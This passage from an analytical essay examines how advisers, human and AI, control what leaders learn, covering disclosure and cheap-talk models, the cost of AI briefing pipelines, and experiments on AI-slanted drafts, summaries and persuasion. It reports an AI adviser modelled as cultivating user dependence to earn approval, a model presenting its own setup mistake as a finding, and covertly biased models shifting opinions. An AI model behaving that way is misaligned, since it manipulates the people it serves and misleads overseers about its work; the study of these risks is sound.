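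The model comes closest to gatekeeping when the adviser has background information that would make the leader's own research easier. An adviser whom the leader can overrule will share it only if *β* > *e*, where *β* is congruence from the adviser's side, the fraction of *b* that the adviser can expect when the leader's favourite project goes ahead. The better informed advisers are, the more closely their interests must match the leader's before they will share the information.

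In this model, the adviser can withhold information but can't stop the leader from investigating. A real gatekeeper can sometimes block the leader's investigation by refusing appointments and holding back papers. In the extreme case, *E* falls to zero and the adviser's real authority equals *e*, so it is limited only by the adviser's own ignorance. Other advisers can prevent this by telling the leader what the gatekeeper withholds.

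### Advisers who can hide evidence but not fake it

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies what a decision maker can learn from people who want to influence the decision. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives two conditions for the decision maker to learn everything. Messages must be verifiable, so that advisers can stay silent but can't lie, and whatever the truth is, at least one adviser must want the decision maker to know it.

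Suppose a construction minister wants a dam, a finance minister doesn't, and both have a study of what it would cost. The construction minister will show the study to the leader if it is favourable, and the finance minister will if it is unfavourable. The leader therefore learns the truth without having to trust either of them.

If the construction minister were the only one with the study, he or she would show it to the leader if it was favourable and otherwise keep quiet. A leader who knew the study existed could still guess from the silence that it was unfavourable. But gatekeepers can often keep the leader from learning that a study exists, and then the leader can't make this guess.

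The condition fails when every adviser wants to hide the same thing, such as a past mistake that both ministers approved. Also, as Vaccari (2023) points out, much information cannot be fully verified, and people can often misreport it without too much difficulty.

### Advisers who can say anything

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for claims that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can verify. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a leader who hears cheap talk from two advisers, both of whom know the truth.

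A single biased adviser can credibly tell a leader roughly, but not exactly, what the right decision is. Suppose the right budget for a programme is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100 million, and the adviser always wants $2.5 million more than the right amount. If the leader believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them. But the adviser can credibly name one of four ranges: $0 to $10 million, $10 to $30 million, $30 to $60 million, or $60 to $100 million. The leader then spends the amount in the middle of the range. When the right budget is exactly $10 million, the adviser wants $12.5 million, which is equally far from the two nearest midpoints, $5 million and $20 million. Below that point the adviser prefers the lower midpoint, and above it the higher one, so the adviser has no reason to name the wrong range. If the adviser wanted $25 million or more above the right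 amount, no such division would work and the leader would learn nothing.

Krishna and Morgan show that a second adviser who is biased in the same direction adds nothing, even though both advisers know everything, and that hearing both can be worse than hearing one. In one of their examples, the second adviser wants about $11 million too much on this scale. The highest range in the equilibrium they describe runs from about $34 million to $100 million, so the leader often learns less than from the first adviser alone.

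It helps to consult two advisers with opposite biases. A figure that both accept is easier to believe, because an error in either direction would have given one of them a reason to object. Krishna and Morgan find that consulting both is better than consulting one unless both are extremists, in which case the leader learns nothing from either. In their model, the advisers speak in turn, each knowing about the other, and never reveal everything they know. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that they may reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

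Full disclosure is easier when a decision has several parts. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) proves that a leader with more than one adviser can then generally learn everything. Roughly, the leader relies on each adviser for the part of the question where that adviser has no reason to mislead. For example, a general who wants too large an army may have no stake in how the government splits a fixed health budget between hospitals and clinics. An earlier abstract of the paper gives three conditions that are together sufficient: the advisers report at the same time, their losses grow with the square of the distance from what they want, and their ideal points are linearly independent, which for two advisers means that they don't want to move the decision along the same line.

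Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) later re-examined the conditions for full disclosure when the facts can't take every imaginable value. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, allowed for a leader who has limited options and doesn't know exactly how the two advisers are biased. They proved that if full disclosure is possible, it is also possible in a robust form, where a small deviation by an adviser brings only a small punishment.

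In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) set up a laboratory game in which full disclosure was theoretically possible. Full disclosure occurred in particular settings, but partial disclosure was the norm, and advisers tended to exaggerate. A president with two rival advisers should probably expect to learn more than from either one alone, but not everything.

### When competition makes things worse

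Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can reduce what people learn. In their example, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their drug works. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective.

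Each company sells to 25 percent of patients if both stay silent and to 34 percent if both reveal the facts about their own drugs. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20 percent and its silent rival sells to 40 percent. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing, although the companies would have revealed everything if they had colluded. The problem disappears if each company can also reveal the facts about its rival's drug, because each is then willing to do so.

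A government whose departments report only on their own programmes is much like the first version. Jerry Jones's practice of sending a proposal to the offices most likely to oppose it is closer to the second, because it let departments comment on each other's work. That may have mattered as much as the number of departments he consulted.

Two further conditions are likely to fail when a leader depends on a gatekeeper. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out useful information by sending a lot of useless material, but this can happen to a leader with three hours a day for reading. Rival advisers may also make deals with each other. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model people who bargain over what a decision maker will learn, and a gatekeeper who controls the other advisers' access to the leader has plenty to offer in such a bargain.

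### Five sources, some of them controlled

All these models assume that the other advisers can reach the leader and know something the gatekeeper has not told them. To see how much depends on this, suppose a leader hears from five sources and the gatekeeper controls each with probability *c*, independently of the others. The gatekeeper controls all five with probability *c*⁵, so at least one is free with probability 1 − *c*⁵. The last column gives the chance that a majority (three or more) are free.

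| *c* | At least one free source | At least three free sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

An adviser can control many of the leader's sources before the leader is likely to lose the last free one. In the middle column, raising *c* from zero to 0.4 lowers the chance that at least one source is free by only one percentage point, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowers that chance by 67 points. More sources help as long as *c* is below 1, but at *c* = 0.95 the leader would need 90 of them to be 99 percent sure that at least one was free.

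If limited attention keeps a human adviser from controlling everything, the main protection it gives is to keep *c* clearly below 1. *c* can still be high, because the leader can make up for the rest by listening to more people.

The calculation makes several assumptions, all of which can fail:

- **The leader recognises the free source and trusts it.** At *c* = 0.95, a free source will usually be contradicting four others. A leader who goes with the majority needs three free sources, so the last column is the relevant one. Verifiable evidence solves this problem, because the finance minister's study is convincing however many people disagree with it.
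- **The sources are independent.** Suppose that *c* is 0.4, but that there is also a one-in-ten chance that all five sources get their information from a single briefing the adviser wrote. The chance of at least one free source falls from 99 to 89 percent, and no number of extra sources can raise it above 90. Copies of one AI model could break independence too, if they made the same mistakes.
- **A free source knows what matters.** A friend from outside the government may owe the gatekeeper nothing and still have no idea that a memo has gone missing.
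- **Control is all or nothing.** In practice an adviser might influence half of what a source says. *c* is therefore not the same as coverage.

### Oberman's model of growing reliance

In the models so far, the leader decides whether to follow advice by reasoning about the adviser, but willingness to follow advice can also grow out of habit. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice. People have long hoped that such a system would be safe, since a person is always free to ignore it. Oberman examines what happens when using the advice makes people more inclined to follow it.

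In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. After a year, the person follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone. The person's goals haven't changed, but they no longer overrule the assistant.

Let *r* be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the person does what the adviser says with probability *r*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to:

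next *r* = (1 − *d*) × *r* + *g* × (1 − *r*)

Here *d* is how fast reliance fades, and *g* is how much the adviser's message increases it. Messages that flatter the leader or encourage dependence have a high *g*. Growth slows as *r* approaches 1 because there is less behaviour left to capture. With *g* = 0.01 in every round and no fading, *r* reaches about 10 percent after 10 rounds and 63 percent after 100. With fading, *r* settles at *g*/(*g* + *d*).

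The adviser in this model gets a reward equal to the user's approval in each round. It can answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or send a slightly less useful message that does. The less useful message lowers approval now, but a user who already relies on the adviser questions it less and rates the same answer more highly, so later gains in approval may offset the loss.

### Why sixteen rounds and not fifteen

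In Oberman's numerical example, the adviser gives up 0.1 of approval to send a cultivating message. If *r* is zero when the adviser sends it, the message raises *r* by 0.01 from the next round on, which adds 0.01 of approval in every remaining round. The adviser values each round 95 percent as much as the one before. At the end of a session, the adviser's memory is wiped and reliance goes back to zero.

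In a 15-round session, a cultivating message sent in the first round can benefit the adviser in the 14 rounds that follow. After discounting, those benefits total 0.097, less than the 0.1 that sending the message takes off the adviser's reward. In a 16-round session, 15 rounds follow and the benefits total 0.102. So with the same reward, the adviser that earns the most approval never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

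The number sixteen follows from inputs Oberman picked and is not an estimate for any real product. If each message raised reliance by 0.1 instead of 0.01, three rounds would be enough. If the sessions in his example never ended, the adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until *r* was about 47 percent, and then stop, because too little behaviour would be left to capture. A more patient adviser, for which each round was worth 99 percent of the one before, would continue until *r* was about 90 percent.

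A message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the person was going to do anyway, so checking each message for how much harm it could do doesn't help.

### What an outside cap protects

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. Suppose a person can do either a hard task worth 1 or an easy one worth nothing in each round. Without an adviser, they would always do the hard task. If the adviser pushes the easy one, the person can guarantee only 1 − *r* per round. The guarantee shrinks even if the adviser is benevolent, because the person could not resist if the adviser started giving bad advice.

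An outside cap is a limit on *r* that holds whatever happens between the person and the adviser. In this example, a cap of 30 percent means the person loses at most 0.3 of the guarantee in any round. The general bound is weaker. If *γ* is the value of each round relative to the one before, the total loss of the guarantee is at most the cap divided by (1 − *γ*)². With *γ* = 0.95, this is 400 times the cap, while the most the person could ever gain is 20. The bound is therefore useful only if the cap is below 5 percent.

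A cap also does not restore what a person has already lost by following the adviser. Oberman gives an example with a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. If the adviser always pushes towards the bad state and the cap is 5 percent, the person has a 5 percent chance of moving there in each round. After 50 rounds, the chance of still being in the good state is under 8 percent. The cap has held in every round, but the person is probably in the bad state, where it can guarantee very little. Similarly, a leader who rarely follows bad advice could still start a war or sign a treaty that later independence from the adviser cannot undo.

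A cap also doesn't remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance up to the limit. Sufficiently short sessions do, but they don't limit the influence of an adviser the user already trusts when the session begins. Neither measure protects people from losing skills they no longer practise, and Oberman's model doesn't include that loss.

### Whether a human adviser's limited attention is such a cap

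Limited attention may work like Oberman's outside cap, although he does not claim this. Flattering the leader does not let an adviser read faster or give the adviser a longer day. If an adviser can prepare real advice on only 20 decisions out of 100, the leader can follow that advice on at most 20. An AI adviser that could prepare advice on all 100 would remove this limit, although the leader might still ignore most of it.

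But Oberman's variable is compliance, and the attention cap limits coverage. Either can be high while the other is low. A leader might read only papers that the adviser has edited and still reject every recommendation, which would be full coverage with no compliance. Or the adviser might edit a tenth of what the leader reads and get their way on every decision those papers cover. A count of decisions can also understate the adviser's power, because the 20 that the adviser chooses may be the ones that matter most.

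Oberman also leaves out the way briefings probably influence leaders most. In his model, people either follow the advice or do what they would have done without it. He deliberately excludes cases where someone learns something from the advice and forms their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. A president who reads a slanted summary and then makes up his own mind is in much the same position, and by Oberman's measure he may not have complied at all.

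The adviser and the leader can also weaken the attention cap themselves. An adviser can hire deputies, drive out rivals as Donald Regan did, or serve a leader who wants to read less and see fewer people, as Nixon did. Each of these increases the adviser's coverage without giving the adviser more time, and the working relationship itself can cause the change. Oberman raises a similar doubt about limits that institutions impose on AI advisers, since the people who maintain those limits may come to rely on the same advisers.

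## How much an AI adviser can read and how many briefings it can write

An AI adviser removes the attention cap only if it can read the material that a human gatekeeper leaves unread. In the earlier example, a million words arrive each day and one person reads about 9 percent of them. A leading AI model can read all of them for about $11, but it is less certain that it reads them well and picks out what the leader most needs.

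### The price of a million words

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. At 500 words a page, that is 750,000 words, so a million words is about 1.33 million tokens.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the same firm's index of general ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists its price as $8 per million tokens read (input) and $40 per million tokens written (output).

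Suppose an office divides the million words among 20 instances (running copies) of the model. Each reads 50,000 words and writes 2,500 words of notes. Ten more instances then read all the notes and write the leader's papers for the day, which total 43,000 words, or about three hours' reading. Models reason in text before they answer, which counts as output, so the table includes an assumed five tokens of reasoning for every token of finished text.

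| Step | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a million words | 1.33 million in | $10.67 |
| Writing 50,000 words of notes | 0.40 million out | $16.00 |
| Reading the notes ten times | 0.67 million in | $5.33 |
| Writing 43,000 words for the leader | 0.34 million out | $13.76 |
| Total | | $45.76 |

That is about $16,700 a year. The allowance for reasoning is a guess and could be far too low. When Artificial Analysis ran the model at maximum effort, the tasks in its index cost an average of $26.54 each. If all 30 jobs cost that much, the total would be $796 a day, or about $291,000 a year. For the reading alone, twelve people working six hours each at $50 an hour would cost $3,600 a day.

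At the 103 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured, the model writes each set of notes in a little over three minutes and each of the ten final papers in under six. The instances in each step work at the same time, so the leader's papers are ready in about nine minutes, plus the time the model needs to read the documents. At maximum effort, the index tasks took 44 minutes each, and two steps of that length would take about an hour and a half.

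### Briefing everyone else as well

In the earlier example, twenty officials and friends together read 857,000 words a day before they talk to the leader. A human gatekeeper also can't keep up with that much reading, but Fable 5.2 can do it for about $9.

It could also write a separate set of ten papers for each of the twenty, making 200 papers of 4,300 words each. Repeating the last two steps of the table twenty times would cost about $382. Most of the cost of rereading the notes disappears if the provider stores a processed copy of them. The price tracker ModelIndex's page *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists stored input at $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. The twenty sets would then cost about $280, excluding any charge for storage.

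One system could therefore write briefings for both the leader and the leader's other advisers, for the price of a few hours of a consultant's time. Jerry Jones's method of consulting likely opponents works only if those opponents have information of their own, and they would have less of it if their briefings came from the same system as the leader's. A treasury secretary could refuse such a briefing, but is also short of time and so has a reason to accept it.

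### How accuracy changes with length

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including its instructions and its own answer. Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, so the day's million words don't all fit. It can write at most 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, in one response, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

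Even when a document fits, the model may miss what matters in it. Modarressi and colleagues tested this in *NoLiMa* (2025) with questions that share almost no words with the sentence that answers them. For example, a text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question ask which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 99.3 percent on short texts but 69.7 percent on texts of 32,000 tokens, about 24,000 words. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. A gatekeeper's work is more like this than like a keyword search, because an important paper often doesn't name the decision it bears on.

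Newer models do much better with long inputs. In February 2026 Anthropic published results from another test, in which a model must find a particular one of eight nearly identical passages hidden in a long text. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, scored 18.5 percent. The test is easier than gatekeeping in one respect, because the question specifies what to look for.

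Dividing the material among 20 instances keeps each input to about 67,000 tokens, where accuracy should be better, but it makes connections between papers easier to miss. If a defence paper contradicts a treasury paper and the office assigns papers at random, the chance that the same instance reads both is about one in twenty. With two instances reading half a million words each, the chance would be one in two, but models are less reliable at that length. The notes might preserve enough of both papers for a later instance to notice the conflict. Sorting the papers by subject first would also help, except where subjects overlap, as they did for the staff secretary's deputies.

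### Fatigue and long runs

The best-known evidence that people decide worse as a session wears on comes from parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges whose day was divided by two food breaks. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of each session. That share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break.

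Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last in a session and lost more often. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they adjusted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to argue that the way judges time their cases could account for a good part of the decline. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly unfavourable ones for the end. A drop from 65 percent to almost nothing is also implausibly large for an effect of tiredness or hunger alone.

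This disagreement matters little, because never tiring is a small part of what an AI system adds. A gatekeeper who read 24 hours a day at the average speed would get through about 343,000 words, a third of the inflow. An AI system reads the rest because it is fast and many instances can run at once.

AI models don't tire, but their work can still go wrong over a long run. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models manage a simulated vending machine business. In some runs, even the best models misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. The failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a bigger window would not have prevented them.

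By late 2026 the best models could manage roughly a day's work, but not reliably. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models had to keep up with changing duties for nine simulated hours while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the others completed fewer than 20 percent. If results on different days were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete five days in a row only about 16 percent of the time. Anthropic's user guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, says the model may stop before the work is done and that its caution can build up.

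These problems are easier to fix than an aide's fatigue. An office can end the run and start a new instance, losing only what the old one had learned and not written down. An AI adviser that followed one negotiation for six months would encounter these problems, but the instances in the briefing example hardly would, because they need to run for only a few minutes.

### How instances differ from deputies

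Human deputies carry out only part of what a gatekeeper wants, because they misunderstand instructions and have loyalties and careers of their own.

Instances of one model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to text. An instruction can also reach 20 instances word for word, because it doesn't have to pass along a chain as Bartlett's stories did. The instances may still misread it, but most will probably do so in the same way, and whoever wrote it can correct it for all of them at once.

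Chiefs such as Donald Regan were wary of good deputies, who could become rivals for their jobs. A gatekeeper who uses an AI system doesn't face that risk from its instances, and so has no reason to choose a weak system. A gatekeeper who wants to slant the leader's reading also has fewer people to confide in. But unlike a quiet word to a deputy, which leaves no record, a written instruction to an AI system can remain in its logs, where an investigator could find it.

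Control loss remains, because it also occurs as information passes up the hierarchy. In the example, each of the first twenty instances reduces 50,000 words to 2,500. The instances that write the final papers receive only these summaries, so they cannot use anything the first twenty left out.

Shared weights also make it harder to catch omissions by having two readers look at the same paper. Suppose that each reader misses an important point 10 percent of the time. Two people who err independently will both miss it 1 percent of the time. If *p* is the chance that one reader misses the point and *ρ* is the correlation between the readers' errors, the chance that both miss it is:

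*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 5.5 percent. With *ρ* = 1, it is 10 percent and the second reader adds nothing. Instances of the same model usually write with some randomness, so their answers sometimes differ and *ρ* is below 1. But it is surely higher than for two people from different departments, and a human gatekeeper with twelve deputies gets twelve points of view even without wanting them.

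### Coordination among many agents

More instances don't always get more done. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a database, and several agents on one task have to avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he observed that adding people to a late project makes it later. The paper notes that researchers have found similar limits when adding agents, which they attribute to redundant output, too little diversity and growing coordination overhead.

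Whether several AI agents do better than one depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, in 180 combinations of model, organisation and task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, agents under a central coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, all four ways of organising several agents did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

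A gatekeeper's work includes both kinds of task. Summarising 400 separate papers is easy to divide among many instances, but choosing the five the leader should see first is not, because the importance of each paper depends on the other 399. This suggests using many instances for the reading and few for the final choice, which is also how a human staff secretary's office works.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two projects at Anthropic to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. In the first, one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days, and they wrote roughly 6 billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so that any agent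 could look up which statements were ready to work on.

In the second project, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, using a third as many tokens. One agent led the other 999, which by Graicunas's formula have 997,002 cross relationships among themselves. The agents avoided most of these by using a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. The first limit the team ran into was hardware. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so the team gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

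Two billion tokens would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's price for output. At that total, each agent averaged about 19 tokens a second, less than a fifth of the speed Artificial Analysis measured. The agents presumably spent much of the remaining time running tools and waiting for the computer to check their proofs.

One AI adviser might not be able to direct 999 readers equally well. The agents began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project, so much of the work of dividing up the problem was already done. More importantly, a computer checked every proof, so the lead didn't have to judge whether a helper's work was sound, but no program can check whether a summary has left out the point that would have changed a president's mind.

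The arrangement suits what agents currently do well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. An AI system that briefs one leader is the easier case, and twenty AI advisers working for twenty rival officials would be the harder one.

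### Reading everything and knowing what matters

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. They were better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at those that involve judgement.

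Two of the failures would matter in a briefing. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, though its own setup mistake had caused them. Fable 5.1, asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, included so much information that the result was hard to read. A human designer produced a simple chart, much as the staff secretary had cut seven pages to one small sheet.

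A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models and found that none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to which model would make the better adviser. If the two reports used comparable tasks and grading, Claude models improved from 65 to 82 percent within a month, so this weakness may not last.

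The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If that carries over to briefings, an AI gatekeeper would tend to choose its own summary over a department's memo, even without being told to.

The remaining errors may be hard for a leader to notice. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a management professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind people in parts of many tasks. He finds that these gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. A leader can catch a memo that cites a nonexistent treaty much more easily than an accurate memo that puts the third most important point first.

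Poor judgement makes an AI adviser less useful, but it doesn't reduce the adviser's coverage. A leader whose papers are all badly chosen still depends just as much on the adviser that chose them. Poor judgement also gives little protection against deliberate slanting. An adviser has to judge what matters across every subject to brief a leader well on everything, but it can slant the briefing on tariffs just by finding everything about tariffs and treating it differently, which is the sort of clearly defined task that models do well.

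### Limits that remain

Reading speed and working hours no longer limit how much written material an AI adviser can handle for one leader's office. The limits on directing assistants and keeping them to their instructions have shrunk, and so has the gap in judgement. Three other limits have little to do with the adviser's capacity.

An AI system can read only what its owners give it access to. The confidentiality that kept some national security papers from the elder Bush's staff secretary would also keep them from an AI system, however fast it could read. A human staff secretary with access to every department's files could still read only a few of them. An AI system can read nearly everything it has access to, so the decision to grant access now limits how much an adviser reads, as slow human reading used to.

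An AI adviser can't read information that nobody writes down, such as a senator's tone of voice on the phone or an old friend's remark over dinner. Recording and transcription could capture some of it at little cost. If twenty officials each talked for eight hours a day at 160 words a minute, they would produce about 1.5 million words of transcript a day, which Fable 5.2 could read for about $16. The obstacle is getting people to agree to be recorded, and those with something delicate to say would probably still say it in private.

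The leader still reads about 43,000 words a day, so more than 95 percent of the million words must go unread or be condensed, whoever does the condensing. A human gatekeeper is constrained by their own limited hours, but the leader's limited hours don't constrain a tireless adviser and make its work hard to check. Suppose the million words consist of 400 papers, and the leader spends 42 minutes a day reading four randomly chosen papers in full. If the adviser has wrongly held back 120 of the 400, the leader has a 76 percent chance of coming across at least one that day. If the adviser has held back only four, the chance is about 4 percent.

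## Experiments on AI summaries, drafts and advice that steer people

An AI adviser that writes every briefing gains power only if the briefings change what the leader decides. Experimenters can test this by giving people different versions of a text, or differently biased advisers, and comparing what they then think or do. On average, people move towards the slant of the AI they use, and many don't notice the slant.

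### Slanted drafts

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of the writers an assistant set up to favour one answer. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own attitudes. Both the posts and attitudes shifted towards the assistant's side. The survey is stronger evidence that the writers' views changed, because people may accept a suggested sentence just to save typing.

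The same group then tested weightier topics in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). Attitudes again converged on the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the published version in March 2026. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The researchers had expected either measure to protect people, as it does with misinformation.

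One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with such an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas it suggests. An official who drafts a memo this way could pass the AI's slant on to the leader while believing the argument was their own. A count of the words the AI wrote would then understate its influence.

### A biased adviser and a city budget

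Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested a situation closer to that of a leader with an adviser. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city mayor and divide money among four services. Each participant made a first division, discussed it in a chat with an AI model, and then made a final one. The researchers had instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling the participants.

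The largest changes came from people whose model leaned against their own party. The table gives them in percentage points of the budget.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both groups, about 8.4 percent of the budget moved after a short chat. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis, so a fact-checker might have found little to correct in either. The conservative model's messages focused on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model's focused on equality and vulnerable residents.

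Fisher and colleagues found that 54 percent of participants with a biased model recognised the bias, but found no sign that recognising it protected them. That comparison included fewer than 200 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less influenced on some measures. In a separate task about obscure political topics, the conservative model had no detectable effect on Republicans' support for conservative causes, probably because they already supported those causes.

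People also defer to AI on non-political questions. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. In Oberman's terms, their reliance on the AI for this task was about 0.33.

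### Persuasion at machine speed

An adviser can also try to persuade the leader through direct argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a bigger model. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

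*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

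The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. Before, it had answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, the AI did no better than debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

So a human adviser's limited speed caps how much they can persuade as well as how much they can read. An AI adviser's greater speed matters most when a leader chats with it. In a one-page briefing, its advantage may largely disappear, because the page has room for only so many claims, whoever writes it.

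Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading helps less if a leader signs an order the same day they get the advice, because the order stays in place after the advice has stopped influencing them.

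### What AI summaries leave out and change

Of summaries, drafts and advice, summaries are closest to a briefing. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) checked 41,331 summaries that the AI built into three web browsers had produced from 13,777 news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The other 14.7 percent could not be verified from the article. These figures cover only what a summary includes, so a summary that left out the most important fact could still score 100 percent.

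In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians made 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but the problems they raised were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. One summary described a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe".

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found, by contrast, that clinicians who reviewed summaries of simulated records thought AI was better than their colleagues at not omitting important information. But only 40.5 percent agreed that the AI summaries were free of superfluous material, compared with 91.9 percent for the clinicians' summaries. Omissions are easier to avoid in a longer summary, but a staff secretary who has to fit everything on one small sheet can't write one, and neither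 could an AI system with the same limit.

AI summaries also change the emphasis of what they condense:

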